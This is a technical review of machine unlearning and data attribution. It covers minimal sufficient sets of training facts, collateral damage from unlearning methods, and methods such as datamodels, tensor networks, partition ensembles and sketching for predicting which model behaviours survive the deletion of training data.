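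Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules, such as the one that links Wyatt to Camila. For more than half of the relationships, they found between 6 and 17 minimal sets. They taught the facts to four language models and tried four methods for removing one relationship at a time. For each attempt, they measured recall, the share of the closest minimal set that the model forgot, and accuracy, the share of all other facts that it kept.

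No method reached 0.8 on both recall and the share of other facts kept. The best result came from Llama2-7b with gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse. When the model kept at least 80 per cent of the other facts, average recall was 0.75. Raising recall to at least 0.8 when removing a single relationship erased 23 per cent of the other facts. The damage was greater to other family relationships than to birthplaces and jobs.

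Even a recall of 0.75 may leave the target deducible. By definition, if a model forgets only part of a minimal set and no other facts, the target still follows from what remains. The measure is also stricter than testing the model's own answers, because models often fail to combine facts from separate documents without written reasoning. It matters most when a person can question the model and draw the conclusion themselves.

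Real knowledge rarely comes with a complete list of rules, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a test that doesn't need one. The test extracts facts related to the target from the model, along with the model's confidence in each, and a second language model judges whether the target follows from them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that common benchmarks still overlook whether a target can be reconstructed from related facts. It treats removal as searching backwards from the target to find which premises to cut.

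Connections to other facts do not always protect a fact from unlearning. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied facts about Harry Potter and US senators in four models. Before unlearning, the models more often recalled facts that had more connections to other knowledge, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. They report that unlearning reversed this relationship. If only redundancy mattered, well-connected facts should have survived best. One possible explanation is that suppressing a fact also suppresses related ones, so a fact with many connections is weakened by changes aimed at its neighbours.

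### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) looked for this kind of spread in 12 removal methods. They measured how much each method changed the sensitivity of the model's loss to its weights on three kinds of text: the target, neighbouring material that the model should keep, and unrelated text. They also measured how much accuracy the model lost on questions about the first two. The table shows percentage changes relative to the original model for three of the methods, used to remove hazardous knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B.

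| Method | Sensitivity, target | Sensitivity, neighbouring | Sensitivity, unrelated | Accuracy lost, target | Accuracy lost, neighbouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 48 | 28 |
| NPO | 6.1 | 12.2 | 1.9 | 29 | 16 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.2 | 6.9 | 15.3 | 55 | 57 |

Of the 12 methods, only RMU changed the target more than the neighbouring material without disrupting unrelated text, and even then the model lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on neighbouring subjects. Of the others, three changed almost nothing, four changed the neighbouring material at least as much as the target, and four disrupted the whole model. NPO would have looked precise if the target had been compared only with unrelated text.

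Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that sensitivity does not measure lost knowledge. Across the 12 methods, the gap in sensitivity between target and neighbouring text was almost uncorrelated with the gap in accuracy (−0.13). The results also varied by model. RMU was fairly precise on the Llama models, changed neighbouring text more than the target in Zephyr-7B, and had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B.

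They also tested how easily the knowledge returned. Models that had changed a lot on the target but little on unrelated text regained much of their accuracy. Models that had lost their general abilities regained little, but only because they no longer worked properly. Resistance to recovery is therefore evidence of successful removal only if the rest of the model still works.

Ataee and Triantafillou apply the distinction between untraining and unlearning to the benchmarks. They class the questions about hazardous knowledge as a test of unlearning, and two other benchmarks, one with invented authors and one with news articles, as closer to untraining. On these two, most methods barely changed the models' sensitivity. This could mean that the methods removed the few traces the examples had left, or that they failed to remove the knowledge. Measuring sensitivity does not distinguish between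 these explanations.

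## Predicting which behaviours survive a deletion

Retraining a model without some documents shows which behaviours it keeps, but a developer considering thousands of possible deletions cannot retrain for each one. If the developer knew every combination of documents that could teach a behaviour, they could easily deduce whether it would survive any deletion. In practice the developer has to estimate this, and the available methods differ most in how they handle clusters of documents that teach the same thing.

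### Sufficient sets

A sufficient set is a set of training examples that produces a behaviour without help from the other examples under study. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. The duplicate documents about the mill form two minimal sufficient sets of one document each, and the two premises form a single set of two. A behaviour survives a deletion if at least one minimal sufficient set remains intact, so a deletion destroys the behaviour only if it removes at least one member of every set. (For behaviours that come in degrees, such as the loss behind the deletion floor, the developer first has to choose a threshold.)

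This rule assumes that adding data never removes the behaviour. The assumption fails if the training set contains a document that teaches the model to refuse questions about mills, since deleting that document brings the answer back. It also failed in Clarke and colleagues' image classifier, where adding some of the correctly labelled images weakened the patch's effect. It can also fail under a fixed training budget.

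Suppose the assumption holds and a developer deletes each example independently with probability p. A behaviour that any one of k examples can produce disappears only if all k are deleted, so it survives with probability 1 − pᵏ. A behaviour that needs m examples together survives with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. For three examples and p = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.999 and 0.729.

Many behaviours combine the two patterns. Heidari and colleagues consider questions that a model can answer if its training data include at least one member from each of several sets of interchangeable sources. If the sets have sizes k₁, k₂ and so on, the behaviour survives with probability (1 − p^k₁)(1 − p^k₂)…, with one factor for each set.

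| What the behaviour needs | Survival, p = 0.1 | Survival, p = 0.5 | Smallest deletion that destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three examples | 0.999 | 0.875 | 3 |
| Two premises with three copies each | 0.998 | 0.766 | 3 |
| The first example alone, or the other two together | 0.981 | 0.625 | 2 |
| Any two of three examples | 0.972 | 0.500 | 2 |
| All three examples | 0.729 | 0.125 | 1 |

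### Random and targeted deletion

Suppose ten documents in a training set of a million state where the mill is, and any one of them is enough for a model to learn the answer. Deleting each document independently with probability 0.1 removes about 100,000 documents, but the chance of losing the answer is one in ten billion. If a developer instead deletes only those ten documents, the model always loses the answer, even though 99.999 per cent of the data remains. A behaviour's survival under random deletion is therefore almost no evidence of what will happen if a developer deletes all the documents that support it.

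Deletion requests may also come in clusters. If one publisher owns all ten documents and withdraws them together with probability 0.1, the answer survives with probability 0.9. Each document is as likely to be deleted as before, but the deletions are no longer independent.

### Fitting a formula to random subsets

A developer who does not know the sufficient sets can train many models on random subsets and fit a formula to the results. Ilyas and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Datamodels*. For each test image, they fitted a linear function of the keep indicators,

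predicted output = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + … + θₙzₙ,

where the output is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class. They trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and between 600,000 and 1.5 million more for each of three other subset sizes. The same models served for all 10,000 test images. On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the outputs of retrained models, averaged over 100 runs per subset.

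The researchers then looked for the smallest deletion that would make the classifier misclassify a test image. They removed the training images with the largest weights and retrained to check the result. For about half of 300 test images, removing 250 training images or fewer (0.5 per cent of the training set) was enough, although the paper's introduction gives the number as under 200. For a fifth of the test images, fewer than 40 were enough, whereas the best alternative search needed over 600 to reach the same share. These numbers are upper limits, because a linear formula may miss smaller sets that would also work.

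The formula also predicted the effects of deletions unlike those in its training data. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images, chosen by their similarity to the test image or by their weights in the formula, and the predicted effects had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the true ones. On this dataset, the effect of many targeted deletions is therefore close to the sum of the removed images' individual effects, and they consider it an open question why. But the correlation pools deletions of very different sizes, so it could be high even if the formula were badly wrong about a few clusters of duplicates.

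The ten documents about the mill show how such an error arises. If the subsets used for fitting include each document with probability α, the best linear weight for one copy is (1 − α)⁹, the probability that the other nine are missing. The table shows the resulting predictions for the four subset sizes in the study. The true loss from deleting all ten copies is 1.

| Share of data in each subset | Weight of one copy | Predicted loss from deleting all ten |
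|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 75% | 0.000004 | 0.00004 |

Only one random half in 1,024 lacks all ten copies, so the data used for the fit show little of their joint effect. Smaller subsets reveal it, but if they are too small, the formula overstates the loss. The prediction is right when each subset contains about 23 per cent of the data, or 42 per cent for a cluster of three copies. In Ilyas and colleagues' results for one test image, fitting the formula to 10 per cent subsets revealed a group of near-duplicates that fitting it to halves missed.

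### Why a good score can hide interactions

Researchers commonly test attribution methods on random subsets too. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, which they calculate as follows:

1. Draw random subsets that each contain the same share of the training data.
2. Retrain on each subset, usually several times with different random seeds, and average the model's outputs for a test question.
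3. For each subset, add up the scores that the attribution method gives to the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the averaged outputs, then average it over many questions.

Both *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) and *RL-IF* (2026) point out that this procedure assumes additive effects. The assumption enters in step 3, where the sum could be replaced with a score for the subset as a whole. The random choice of subsets in step 1 is harder to fix.

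Suppose that in a training set of a million documents, a thousand ordinary documents each add 0.1 to a model's output, and a cluster of ten copies adds 5 as long as at least one copy is present. The other documents have no effect. An attribution method that scores the ordinary documents correctly but gives every copy a score of zero would make predictions that have a correlation of 0.995 with the true outputs over random halves of the training set. If the method is tested on 100 of these halves, there is a 91 per cent chance that every one contains at least one copy, in which case the correlation is exactly 1. But the method predicts that deleting the whole cluster would change nothing, when it would lower the output by 5, about three times the standard deviation of the output across random halves.

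A low score can also mislead, because randomness in training weakens the correlation. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that with R training runs per subset, ordinary correlation shrinks by a factor of

1/√(1 + λ/R),

where λ is the variance due to training noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. The median λ was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT and 0.39 for GPT-2. With the usual five runs, even a perfect method would therefore score only about 0.77 on the image task, compared with 0.98 for BERT. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset, which lets them reproduce the five-run score with between a half and a fifth of the retraining. This makes the test cheaper and more accurate, but the test still covers only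 random subsets.

Heidari and colleagues tested predictors on both kinds of deletion. In their reasoning task with 24 groups of data, they fitted each predictor to the results of 1,024 training subsets. They then used it to predict performance after training on new random subsets, and the change in performance after removing every group that teaches one of the required relations.

| Predictor | Error on random subsets | Error on removing all sources of a relation |
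|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairwise terms | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| With terms for up to three groups | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| With a selection of those terms | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| Kernel method | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Tensor network, sum of products | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor network, chain | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The predictor with selected terms had less than half the error of the linear formula on random subsets, but more than twice the linear formula's error when all the sources of a relation were deleted. A developer who chose a predictor by its performance on random subsets could therefore pick a worse one for targeted deletions. The tensor networks did best on both tests, but their advantage was much smaller on targeted deletions.

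The simpler tensor network is a sum of a few products, each with one factor aⱼ + bⱼzⱼ for every group. It can represent large interactions compactly. A behaviour that needs all of m groups takes one product, z₁z₂…zₘ, and a behaviour that any one of k groups is enough to produce takes two, 1 − (1 − z₁)…(1 − zₖ). This compact form helped in a more realistic test, in which Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on subsets of facts about sport and music. The sum of products explained 67 per cent of the variance in held-out results, and the linear formula explained 58 per cent. In a news classification task with no built-in interactions, simpler predictors generally did better across different numbers of observed subsets.

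### Guaranteed survival

A developer can also build a model whose answers provably survive small deletions. Levine and Feizi (2020) designed a method for this, Deep Partition Aggregation, to protect classifiers against attackers who insert or delete training data. A hash function, which computes a number from an example's content, assigns each example to one of k partitions. The developer trains a separate classifier on each partition, and the classifiers vote on every answer.

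The guarantee follows from counting votes. Deleting an example changes only the partition that contained it, so it changes at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the winner therefore survives any d deletions if 2d < a − b, or if 2d = a − b and the tie-breaking rule favours the winner.

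Suppose 30 of 50 classifiers place the mill on the north bank and 20 place it on the south bank. After any four deletions, north still leads by at least 26 votes to 24. Five deletions could produce a tie at 25. These limits hold regardless of which documents the developer deletes or how those documents interact within a partition.

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions for which half of the test images are still guaranteed a correct answer.

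| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy | Guaranteed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

The guaranteed number cannot exceed half the number of partitions, so large guarantees need many partitions. But each classifier then has fewer examples to learn from, which lowered both accuracy and the guarantee on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. With 1,000 partitions, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.5 per cent, too low for any guarantee to cover half the images.

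The method therefore works only for redundant behaviours, which can be learned from many partitions separately. Two premises in different partitions never train the same classifier, and with 50 partitions, a given pair falls in the same partition only 2 per cent of the time. Such an ensemble would rarely learn where the mill is from the two premises unless the training set contained many versions of both.

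The guarantee also holds only up to a certain number of deleted examples, so it does not cover the deletion of a larger cluster. But the proof requires only that each deletion affects few partitions, so a different hash could help. Levine and Feizi hashed each image by the sum of its pixel values. If documents were instead hashed only by publisher, all of a publisher's documents would go into the same partition, and withdrawing them together would change at most one vote.

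*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, a later extension, strengthens the guarantee by training several classifiers on each example. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee if its conjecture is true and the classifiers need as few examples as possible to learn.

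### Predicting deletions from stored computations

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, aims to predict deletions for an ordinary model without assuming additive effects. Each example has a weight w, which is 0 if the example takes part in training and 1 if the developer removes it. The model's output is then a series around the original model,

f(w) = f(0) + Σ Tᵢwᵢ + Σ Tᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + …

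The first sum contains additive effects, like those that influence functions estimate. The later sums add interactions among two, three or more examples, along with corrections for removing a single example completely. A training set of n examples has about n² second-order terms and n³ third-order terms, far too many to store. Gunn's method stores random mixtures of them instead:

1. Draw a random list of complex numbers ψ, one for each example.
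2. Give example i the weight zψᵢ, where z is an unknown, and carry out the whole of training on polynomials in z, ignoring powers above s.
3. Store the resulting model. For any question about the model, the coefficient of zʳ in the answer is a random mixture of all the terms of order r.
4. Repeat this with k different random lists.
5. To predict a deletion, combine the stored mixtures, using the random numbers that belong to the deleted examples. On average, the terms for all other examples cancel.

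The developer can choose both the deletion and the question after training, without running the training again.

The method relies on an assumption that Gunn calls stability, which requires the overall size of the terms of order r, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, to fall quickly as r grows. In the simplest version, it falls faster than exponentially. The error for d deletions is then at most ε × α(4√d) with probability 1 − δ, where the function α is smaller for more stable outputs and grows with the number of deletions. Training and prediction each take roughly log(1/δ)/ε² times as much computation as for an ordinary model, and storage grows by the same factor, so halving ε quadruples all three. The constants are also large. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formulas in the proof require about 80,000 random lists, each with its own modified training run.

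Clusters of duplicates can violate the assumption. In the earlier ridge regression with ten copies, the overall size of the terms of order r is 0.29ʳ/11 if training finds the exact minimum. The theorem guarantees nothing here, even about a single deletion, because it requires the terms to shrink at least as fast as 0.25ʳ. A series that stops at the third order captures only 25 per cent of the effect of deleting all ten copies.

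Gunn tested the method on microgpt, a minimal language model, after 1,000 steps of training on a list of names. The test was to predict how much the model's loss on the name "max" would rise if all 18 names containing the letter "x" were removed from the training data. With 500 random lists, the second- and third-order predictions were more accurate than the additive one. The terms also shrank faster than exponentially, as the assumption requires. But Gunn tested only one deletion, on a tiny model, and did not measure how stability changes with the size of the model or its training set.

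### Choosing a method

| Method | Deletions it covers | Interactions it can represent | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | Any, but fitted to random subsets | None | Small image classifiers |
| Tensor network | Any combination of groups chosen in advance | Any size, if a compact network can describe them | Small transformers, fine-tuning of models with up to 7 billion parameters |
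| Partition ensemble | Any, up to a guaranteed number | Any within a partition, none between partitions | Small image classifiers |
| Sketching | Small deletions, if the output is stable | Up to the chosen order, which was at most three in the test | microgpt |

If a developer knows which cluster to delete, retraining once without it is more reliable than any of these predictions and takes far fewer runs than fitting a formula or computing a sketch. Four runs are enough to find out how two clusters depend on each other. Prediction is more useful when the developer has many possible deletions to compare, or doesn't know which documents belong to the cluster. In the second case, a method tested only on random subsets may fail to find those documents.
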